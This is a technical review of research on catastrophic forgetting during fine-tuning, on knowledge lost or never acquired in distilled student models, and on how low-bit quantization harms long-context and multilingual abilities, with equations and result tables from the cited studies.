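No test for hidden abilities can establish that an ability is gone for good, and each has its own weaknesses. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a new prompt restores an ability, the model still had it. If the new prompt fails, another might still work. Retraining is a more powerful test, but it can teach the model the answers afresh unless the test questions are separate from the retraining data, as they were in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Researchers also train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read an answer from a model's internal states.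 Probes often solve old tasks that the model's outputs no longer solve, but they show only that the information is present, and the model may have no way of using it.

### Can a model's own text replace its training data?

An old remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes data from earlier training into the new training. Companies rarely publish that data, but a language model can generate text that resembles it. Marek and colleagues used such text to add the missing penalty to the loss:

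$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the parent's and the derivative's predicted probabilities differ on the replayed text.

Researchers trained a tiny model that forgot each arithmetic task when it learned the next. Replay stopped the forgetting completely. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, had the copy write examples of the earlier tasks, and included those examples in the training. They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on maths. Replaying text the model had written itself protected its old abilities as well as replaying the real training data did.

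This was less certain to work for a chat model, which has learned to answer prompts and may not be able to write them. Marek and colleagues gave the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model only the marker that opens a document. The model produced text much like web pages and code files, including the start of a clinical trial report and an essay on Cinderella.

How the text was used mattered more than which model wrote it. Ordinary next-word training on another model's text had increased forgetting, but the KL penalty worked as well on that text as on Llama's own, presumably because it only trains the model to match its parent's predictions.

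Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried a similar idea on a much larger model. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn and had it write 100,000 instructions. Llama and two other models wrote answers and graded them. After training on a mix of this data and medical questions, the model averaged 39.2 on four general tests, compared with 39.0 before this training. Replacing the generated data with one of eight public datasets gave averages between 35.9 and 38.8.

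The advantage of self-generated data is less clear than it appears from these figures. With Llama's own unfiltered answers, the average was 38.8, the same as with the best public dataset. The comparison also does not include a model trained on medical data alone, so it does not show how much forgetting there was to prevent.

Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. When Marek and colleagues added the KL penalty to their experiments with English and Spanish, a small model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter still got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, probably because the training erased some of its English ability rather than making it harder to reach.

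### Why surprising words do the most damage

Some tokens in a training example change a model much more than others. Each token's push on the model's output is the gap between the probability the model gave that token and the target of 100%. A token given 95% probability produces a push of 0.05, while one given 1% produces a push of 0.99, about twenty times as large.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reference solutions to Python problems, and its scores on maths, science and database tasks fell by an average of 34.7%. When they excluded from the training loss every token the model had given less than 40% probability, between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens, those scores fell by only 0.2%. Training on correct answers that the model had written itself also prevented the decline.

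Many of the surprising tokens probably reflect a different way of writing rather than new knowledge. Training on the reference solutions lowered the model's score on Python problems by 2.2%, while training without the surprising tokens raised it by 3.2%. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that training on correct answers can disrupt old predictions if the classifier also learns the answers' style.

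But when a model has to learn new facts, the surprising tokens are the ones that contain them. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, therefore kept all the tokens and changed the learning rate. They proved that the rise in the old loss during one step has an upper limit:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\, \eta \sqrt{L_{\text{new}}} + C_2\, \eta^2 L_{\text{new}}$$

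$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current batch of examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. With a fixed learning rate, the limit is highest at the start of fine-tuning, when the new data is least familiar. The FINCH method sets the learning rate to $\eta = \kappa / \sqrt{L_{\text{new}}}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant, which keeps the first term the same throughout fine-tuning. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1.

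The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, which had to learn facts about invented authors. The last column gives the average change, in points, on four tests of abilities the model already had.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Change in older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
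| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| Leaving out surprising tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Leaving out surprising tokens prevented forgetting here only because the model learned almost nothing. Across two models and three tasks, FINCH reduced the total loss in older abilities by 93%.

That figure may make FINCH look better than it is, because Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary fine-tuning that scored best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues had found that choosing settings this way can cause much avoidable forgetting. A learning rate between the two in the table might have given a better compromise.

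The explanation given for why FINCH works is also uncertain. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient means a larger step. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a high loss does not necessarily lead to a large step. FINCH may instead help because it starts slowly. In the experiments in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the shift that hides old facts occurred early in fine-tuning, and higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

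### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

A model that trains on its own answers rarely trains on tokens to which it assigns very low probability. This fits RL's Razor, Shenfeld and colleagues' idea that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the model close to what it already does.

Their simplest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number. Suppose the parent is shown a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20%, and odd digits the remaining 20%. Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning produces a model that always answers correctly and otherwise stays as close as possible to the parent's probabilities. It gives "4" 75% and "8" 25%, for a KL divergence from the parent of 0.22. Supervised examples might instead teach the model to always answer "8", which is equally correct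 but has a KL divergence of 1.61.

In this experiment, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would change the digit model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself. Both results suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

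Later evidence on the link between KL divergence and forgetting is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six models. Luo and colleagues argue that a small change on the new task does not guarantee a small change on old ones unless the tasks are similar. In their experiments, penalising divergence on the new task hindered learning and did not reliably prevent forgetting.

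They also found substantial forgetting after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks that were unfamiliar to it, then tested it on eleven other benchmarks. Its average score fell from 59.5% to between 50.9% and 53.1% with three standard forms of reinforcement learning, and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting, but earlier studies may have underestimated its losses by using tasks the models already partly knew.

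*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically that supervised fine-tuning on new data alone, if it runs to its optimum, removes the old behaviour entirely, while reinforcement learning barely disturbs it. But this advantage depends on the generous assumption that the goal of reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning also keeps some of the old behaviour when the training data contains old examples.

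Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a lower learning rate removes the difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that a lower rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but kept the model from reaching the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. But in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, better settings removed the difference.

Among released models, it is hard to see a difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues did not separate the two methods in their results for reasoning models because both led to similar forgetting. INTELLECT-2, which forgot very little, and the Qwen maths model that often ignored its prompt were both trained with reinforcement learning. This does not refute the controlled experiments, since released models differ in their parent models and data,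 and many go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. But the method is a poor guide to how much a particular model has forgotten. The size of the training steps, and how far the training answers are from what the model would have written itself, are probably better guides.

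## What do distilled students fail to learn?

A fine-tuned model can get a question wrong because training damaged a capability it already had. A distilled student can also get a question wrong because it never learned to answer it, even though its teacher could.

What a student can learn depends on whether it trains on the teacher's written answers or on its next-token probabilities. DeepSeek fine-tuned its Qwen-based R1-Distill models on written answers, using about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). If the teacher is asked when a bridge opened, its written answer contains a single year, while its probabilities also show how likely it was to give that year or another.

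### Losing a fact or never learning it

A student that scores below its own starting point has lost something. One that scores above its starting point but below its teacher has failed to acquire something. To find out whether distillation is to blame, researchers also have to train the same student on the same data without a teacher. (Pruning and quantization can cost a model rare facts too, but only facts it already had.)

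The type of question also affects how much knowledge a model appears to have lost. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning on a specialised domain cut a model's score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and MedMCQA held steady or rose slightly. The model could still recognise right answers among the options, so it probably still stored many of the facts. A student that never learned a fact should do badly on both kinds of question about it.

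### What students copy from written answers

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitation model's style was very close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time.

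The 13-billion-parameter student learned to sound like its teacher, ChatGPT, but became worse at recalling facts. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

Training on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered raised the score to 27 instead. So few answers can cover only a small part of the test's material, so the gain does not prove that the student learned ChatGPT's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has, in which case the gain came mostly from better elicitation.

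Their imitation models did not improve at coding or problem solving either. That part of the finding is out of date, since students now learn a lot from a teacher's written reasoning. They seem to learn a way of working more than the content. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), reasoning traces with correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base by 23.3 points, to 36.4%. Traces with wrong answers raised it by 21.5 points, even on the problems those traces had got wrong.

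There is little direct evidence on how well released reasoning models recall facts compared with their teachers. Wang (2026) points out in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers usually report scores in maths, science and coding for such students. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead compares two released models with fine-tuned versions of their base models. Qwen3-14B recalled the relevant fact in 76.4% of its answers, compared with 78.9% for the fine-tuned base. For the reasoning version of Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 70.0% and 72.9%.

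Most of this loss did not come from erased facts. The fine-tuned Ministral base recalled the fact in all ten attempts on 582 of 1,000 questions. The reasoning version failed all ten attempts on only three of those 582. Recall fell more for facts that the base recalled only some of the time. This comparison measures what the models lost, not what they failed to learn from a teacher.

### Reasoning improves while recall falls behind

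Training on probabilities usually mixes two signals:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training doesn't use the teacher when $\alpha = 0$, and the student learns only from the teacher when $\alpha = 1$.

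He, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested this loss at two stages of training in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. Their students were OLMo-2 models with about one billion parameters, and the teachers were instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. For pre-training, the students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Mid-training is a later stage that uses a smaller and better selection of text. For this stage, the students started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion.

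In pre-training, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training. In mid-training, reasoning still improved, but no value of $\alpha$ matched ordinary training on factual recall. A 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student showed the same pattern.

The mid-training students did not forget facts on average. Before mid-training, the student averaged 27.2% on three tests of factual recall. Ordinary training raised this to 30.3%, and distillation from the 7-billion-parameter teacher with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised it to 29.0%, a little under 60% of the gain from ordinary training. Distillation raised the student's average on reasoning tests from 10.5% to 36.1%, while ordinary training raised it to 26.1%.

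The distilled student averaged 47.0% on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 41.3% for the ordinary student. A developer who relied on these tests would have missed the problem and concluded that distillation had taught the student more facts.

He and colleagues attribute the difference between the stages to what the student already knew, though the stages also differed in length and learning rate. The training text can't explain the difference, because both stages used the same mixture. The larger teachers also had the facts, since they beat the student on every kind of test.

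### Why an uncertain teacher slows the learning of rare facts

Their explanation starts with the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_T(v)$$

Entropy is near zero when the teacher puts almost all its probability on one token. The teacher's entropy was lower on maths and instructions than on web pages and encyclopedia text. In every kind of text, the teacher's most probable token was correct less often when entropy was high.

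He et al. then sorted factual questions into fifths by the 7-billion-parameter teacher's entropy at the start of the answer. By the end of pre-training without a teacher, a student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy fifth and 5% of those in the highest. So by mid-training, most of what the student still has to learn is what the teacher is least sure about.

The effect on a single rare fact can be calculated. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the right token. In its simplest form, the push that one training step gives towards that token is

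$$g = (1-\alpha)(1-p_S) + \alpha\,(p_T-p_S)$$

Suppose the student gives the right token 1% and the teacher gives it 5%. Ordinary training gives a push of 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is

$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.515$$

The text contributes half its usual push toward the right token, and the teacher adds almost nothing. If the teacher instead gives the right token a 90% probability, the push is $0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.89 = 0.94$, nearly as strong as the 0.99 in ordinary training.

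Once the student's probability for the right answer passes 5%, the signal from the uncertain teacher starts to push it back down. The two training signals balance at 52.5%, which still makes the right answer the student's most likely one, so the student could learn the fact with enough training. With $\alpha = 1$, however, the probability would stop rising at 5%.

These figures assume a temperature of 1. He et al. trained at a temperature of 2, which flattens both models' probabilities but doubles the weight of the gap between them. With a confident teacher, distillation can then give the student a stronger training signal than ordinary training does. This may be why distillation helped recall in pre-training, when the student still had the easy facts to learn. For the highest-entropy facts, however, they measured a signal about half as strong as in ordinary training.

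He and colleagues found that the distilled students fell furthest behind the ordinary ones on the high-entropy facts, which supports their explanation. High entropy may partly reflect a fact's rarity, and rare facts are hard to learn with any method, but rarity alone would hold back both kinds of student equally.

### Using the teacher only where it is confident

He and colleagues used this explanation to design Switch Distillation. In each batch, the student learns from the teacher on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and from the actual text on the rest. The table shows the results with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Post-training here means fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, all without a teacher.

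| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after post-training | Factual recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 30.3% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Standard distillation | 36.1% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% | 28.2% |

Switch Distillation gave the best reasoning scores and stayed within a point of ordinary training on recall. After post-training, it was slightly ahead on recall too, but the difference was not statistically significant on any of the three tests.

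By then, the standard distilled student had also caught up with the ordinary one, mainly because the ordinary student forgot more during post-training. With the 13-billion-parameter teacher, the standard distilled student ended with higher recall than the ordinary one, at 28.4%. Its disadvantage in mid-training therefore does not necessarily carry over to the finished model.

Variations on the method suggest that reasoning can improve without any loss of recall. Switch Distillation gives each confident token four times the weight of any other. Weighting all tokens equally lowered reasoning by 5.4 points and raised recall by about one point, to the level of ordinary training. In another variant, the student learned only the teacher's most probable token at the confident positions. It averaged 30.6% on recall and 38.3% on reasoning, beating ordinary training on both.

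### When students learn from their own text

Training a model on its own answers tends to protect its old abilities. On-policy distillation applies this idea to students by having the student write a text, which the teacher then corrects token by token using its own probabilities. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found that the usual version of this method is poor at passing on facts.

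The reason lies in how the method measures the gap between the two models. The standard measure is the forward KL divergence, which weights each error by the teacher's probability. On-policy distillation usually uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights it by the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

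A student that doesn't know a fact gives the right token very little probability, and reverse KL divergence does little to correct this. Suppose the student gives the token 1%, the teacher gives it 90%, and both divide the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions. If the student learns only from the teacher, the gradient raising the token's logit is 0.89 with forward KL and about 0.07 with reverse KL.

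Tang and Yang separated facts from skills by using tables of random digits as facts, since no model could work out a missing entry by reasoning. Before distillation, the students could recall 20 tables and look up values in a simple sequence. Some teachers could recall five additional tables, and others could carry out calculations with separate branches. After reverse-KL distillation, the students solved 79.1% of problems with unseen branching structures, averaged over four models, but answered only 13.1% of questions about the five additional tables.

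Changing to the forward version raised the score on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B, and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. With this version, it made almost no difference whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

Tang and Yang also tested real facts, training a teacher on 809 questions about recent information until it answered 84.6% correctly. After distillation on the same questions, the student's score fell slightly, from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a maths teacher that scored 43.8% raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. The maths gain is less certain than the failure on facts, because it amounts to 13 of 201 problems, and the facts teacher's student also solved four more maths problems.

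The slow learning of facts in He and colleagues' experiments must have a different cause, since it also occurred with the forward version. The teachers in those experiments were uncertain about the facts, whereas Tang and Yang had trained theirs to recall them. On-policy methods can sometimes teach facts too. Tang and Yang mention earlier work in which a model learned new facts from a copy of itself whose prompt contained them.

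### What is lost when only the top probabilities are kept

Running a large teacher throughout training takes a lot of compute, so developers may save its token probabilities in advance. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi et al., 2025) estimates that saving every probability for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. An obvious shortcut is to save only the probabilities of the $K$ most probable tokens at each position.

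Saving only some of the teacher's token probabilities distorts the student's training targets in two ways. First, the saved probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, so if they originally total 80%, a token with 40% rises to 50%. Second, all other tokens get a target of zero. If the correct token states a rare fact and the teacher gives it only 5%, it may not be saved, and the student then learns to give it zero probability unless the loss also includes the actual next token.

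Anshumann and colleagues distilled a 3-billion-parameter teacher into 300-million-parameter students. Ordinary training, without a teacher, gave a loss of 2.81 on predicting text (lower is better), and distillation with all of the teacher's probabilities gave 2.75. Distillation with only the teacher's 12 most likely next tokens gave 2.87, which is worse than ordinary training. The students needed the probabilities of about 50 of the most likely tokens to do better than ordinary training.

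One remedy is to draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities. A token with 5% probability appears in about 5% of the draws, so the student's training targets match the teacher's distribution on average. Training on about 12 different tokens per position gave the same loss as training on the full distribution.

This kind of damage may not show up in benchmark scores. In a larger experiment with a 3-billion-parameter student, keeping the top 12 tokens made text prediction clearly worse, with a loss of 2.50 compared with 2.37 for ordinary training. Yet the student's average benchmark score was a point higher. Anshumann and colleagues did not test factual recall separately, so it is unknown how many rare facts the student fails to learn because of the shortcut.

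### How much can a small student hold?

A model can store only a limited amount of information per parameter, so a much smaller student could not hold all of a large teacher's knowledge even with perfect training. A fact such as the year a museum opened has to be stored because reasoning cannot produce it.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,300 facts, ranging from well known to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On this trend, a student with a hundredth of its teacher's parameters would score about 32 points lower. Newer models scored no higher on these facts than older models of the same size, although scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month. This would explain why small models can catch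 up with much larger ones in reasoning but not in knowledge.

The trend is only a rough guide to any one model. Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so cautious models seem to know less than they do. The trend also reflects how developers usually train models of each size, and those models might be able to hold more knowledge. Size can't explain the recall gap that He and colleagues found, since their distilled and ordinary students were the same size. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher also generally produced better students than their 13-billion-parameter one, so a larger teacher is not always better.

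### Should developers report what a student lost?

Wang argues that anyone who publishes a distilled model should also publish a "Distillation Loss Statement". In it, the publisher would name the abilities that matter for the model's intended use, report how far the student falls short of its teacher on them, and explain why the remaining losses are acceptable. Wang's reason is that distillation makes the student match its teacher only on what the training and the tests measure. Similar scores on a maths test don't show that both models know the same rare facts or are equally good at recognising when they don't know something.

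Wang concedes that a student shouldn't copy everything its teacher does, and that some abilities are hard to measure, especially when the teacher is available only through a company's service. Asking developers to report only the losses relevant to the intended use keeps the work manageable, but it would also let them decide which losses are relevant.

Comparing a student with its teacher is also not enough to explain a loss, because a one-billion-parameter student will recall fewer facts than a seven-billion-parameter teacher however it is trained. The problem that He and colleagues found became visible only because they also trained the same student without a teacher. A useful statement would include the student's scores before distillation, its scores on a test where it has to produce facts without seeing any options, and, if the developer can afford the extra training run, the scores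 of the same student trained without a teacher.

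## Which skills suffer most under low-bit quantization?

Quantization harms some skills more than others, even though it adds no training examples that might favour one over another. Models stored with 8 bits per weight keep nearly all of their measured abilities. Researchers have found heavy losses at 4 bits or fewer in searching very long texts, working in languages other than English and following long chains of reasoning. These losses vary greatly with the model and the rounding method.

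### How rounding damages a model

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, describe the simplest way to round. A set of weights shares one step size $\Delta$, and the computer stores each weight $w$ as a whole number of steps $q$:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. When the model runs, the computer multiplies $q$ by $\Delta$ to get an approximate weight. With 4 bits, $q$ runs from −7 to 7, so the step is one seventh of the largest weight. The table shows four weights after rounding. In the last row, a weight of 7.00 replaces 0.70.

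| | Step | 0.12 becomes | −0.33 becomes | 0.26 becomes | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0055 | 0.121 | −0.331 | 0.259 | 0.70 |
| 4 bits | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 bits | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 4 bits with an outlier | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.00 |

With 3 bits, 0.12 and 0.26 round to the same number. With the outlier, the step between representable values is so large that the other three weights round to zero. Developers therefore often give each group of 128 weights its own step, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its group. In a model with 103 billion parameters, Marchisio and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding with one step per column lowered maths scores in languages other than English by 8.8%, compared with 2.9% for rounding in small groups.

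Outliers also occur in a layer's inputs. The layer multiplies each weight by an input, so an error of 0.03 in a weight becomes an error of 3 in the product when the input is 100, compared with 0.03 when the input is 1.

The common 4-bit methods deal with these problems differently. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel part of the error. AWQ finds the channels with the largest inputs and scales up their weights before rounding, which reduces the relative error in those weights. The NF4 format places more of its 16 levels near zero, where most weights lie. GPTQ and AWQ need calibration text, a sample of text to run through the model, while NF4 does not. Developers nearly always use English for calibration, according to *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026).

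How much performance a model loses under low-bit quantization depends on the method and the model's size. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations, counting only the part of each score above chance. When precision fell from 4 bits to 3, the share of original performance that models kept dropped by a median of 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which stores outlier weights separately at higher precision. With 4-bit GPTQ, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters kept 98% of its performance and one with 0.6 billion kept 71%.

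They also looked into why the same rounding errors hurt some tasks more than others, with common sense, for instance, outlasting knowledge and reasoning at 3 bits. For each layer, they compared the correct output (the signal) with the error in it (the noise). Measured in decibels, the ratio splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = M + S - N$$

$M$ is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, and it is the same for every task. $S$ depends on how strongly a task's inputs act on the original weights, and $N$ on how strongly they act on the errors. Tasks differed most in $N$. A skill suffers when its inputs are large where the rounding errors are large.

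### Why long texts are harder

Models that accept 128,000 tokens can read a whole novel at once, but this takes a lot of memory, which makes quantization especially attractive. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) applied five quantization methods to each of five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on 9,700 examples. The models had to find facts hidden in long texts, check claims about novels, write biographies, and write stories under many constraints.

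Both 8-bit methods lost less than one point on average. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. The losses were largest when models had to find hidden facts, and they grew with text length. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy averaged across the models fell by up to 23 points with 4-bit methods.

These averages hide a large difference between models. In ONERULER, a test of finding hidden facts in 26 languages, NF4 lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5 72B's by 0.6. The two models are almost the same size and used the same format, so neither size nor the number of bits explains the difference. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the numbers that encode word positions may build up over a long text. That could explain why length matters, but not why only Llama's score fell. The result matters in practice because NF4 is the default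 4-bit format in widely used software, including Hugging Face's library.

Low-bit quantization can largely preserve performance on long texts. A model caches intermediate results for the text it has read, and developers can quantize this cache as well as the weights. *D-Quant* (2026) introduces a method that uses 2.26 bits per cached value. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 70.9% on tests with 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.1% without quantization and 57.1% with the best competing low-bit method.

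In *Compress and Forget* (2026), 4-bit quantization made three models less accurate at retrieving an item when other items with related meanings competed with it. The effect reversed when the competing items were arbitrary. Quantization may blur the distinctions between similar items more than it harms retrieval in general. Even 8-bit quantization caused a small loss in two of the three models.

Two of the smaller losses that Mekala and colleagues report are hard to interpret. Accuracy on claims about novels barely fell, but the unquantized models scored only about 30% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so scores had little room to fall. Biography scores fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points at 4 bits, mostly because models more often gave answers with no factual claims, so the drop may not reflect lost knowledge. Llama-3.1 70B gave such answers 29% of the time before quantization and 52% with NF4.

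### Do other languages lose more than English?

Marchisio and colleagues ran the first large study of this question, testing four models of 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. With the coarsest 4-bit rounding, the largest model lost 0.7% in languages with Latin script and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, averaged over tests of knowledge, translation and answering in the right language. The gap was larger in maths, where a 35-billion-parameter model lost 2.2% in English and an average of 13.1% in five other languages.

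Two studies from 2026 found larger losses in much smaller models. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantized two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits using GPTQ and English calibration text. He measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between as it predicts a text, and accuracy on a translated version of MMLU. The last column of the table corrects his accuracy figures for chance, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

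| Model and language | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, English | 1.35 | 64.7% | 41.8% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Japanese | 3.04 | 52.1% | 30.7% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Korean | 3.49 | 50.0% | 28.1% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 1.39 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 2.79 | 41.6% | 30.4% | 33% |

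Perplexity rose far more in Japanese and Korean than in English, but the Qwen model's accuracy fell by 21 to 23 points in all three languages. The accuracy drops were similar only because the Japanese and Korean scores were closer to chance before quantization. In Korean, the quantized model did little better than guessing.

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested four Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with about 2 or 4 billion parameters. The study used NF4, which needs no calibration text, so English calibration text cannot explain its results. In three of the four models, the average loss in seven other languages was larger than the loss in English. In the smallest Gemma model, the other languages lost an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for English. Some of these figures mean little. For example, the larger Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi before quantization, on a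 test where guessing gives 10%, so it was already failing to produce valid answers.

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, reached the opposite conclusion with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used k-quantization, a method popular for running models on home computers, which gives more bits to weights that seem important on a calibration text. They made three versions, one each with English, Norwegian and Malayalam calibration text, and shrank the model to as little as a sixth of its original size. They found no significant difference between the three versions on questions in English and Norwegian.

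Their experiment is narrower than its title suggests. The significance tests compare calibration texts rather than how much the model lost in each language, so a larger loss in Norwegian that affected all three versions would not have shown up. The researchers used Malayalam only as calibration text and never asked the model a question in it. Norwegian is also a favourable case because it is closely related to English and uses the same script. Thomas adds that a 70-billion-parameter model has more redundancy than a 3-billion one and can better absorb rounding errors.

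Evidence from other methods partly supports the null result on calibration. Chimoto and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits and tested them in ten languages. With GPTQ, replacing English calibration text with a multilingual mix lowered perplexity by up to 3.52, while AWQ was less sensitive to the choice of text. But for the Llama model with GPTQ, the mix raised accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU only from 48.9% to 50.5%, with a margin of error of about one point on each figure. Swahili calibration text lowered accuracy to 44.3%. Better calibration text seems to improve perplexity more than it improves answers, though a poor choice can reduce accuracy.

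Perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy in Thomas's experiments too. He added small trainable corrections for each language to the quantized models. In the Llama model, these corrections reversed 69% of the rise in perplexity but only 17% of the loss in accuracy.

A language's script does not consistently explain the losses either. Mekala and colleagues found that GPTQ hurt performance slightly more in languages with non-Latin scripts, while NF4 hurt it more in languages with Latin script. With NF4, scores on their long texts fell by at most 4.6 points in English and by 14 in other widely used languages. Much of that gap may come from Llama-3.1 70B, one of five models tested, because its 59-point fall alone lowers the average by about 12 points. In Soualhi's study, the larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic but only 3.9 in Hindi, although neither language uses Latin script. The amount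 of training text in a language may matter more. Marchisio and colleagues found larger losses in languages with less text in a public web collection, but they could only assume that their models' training data had similar proportions.

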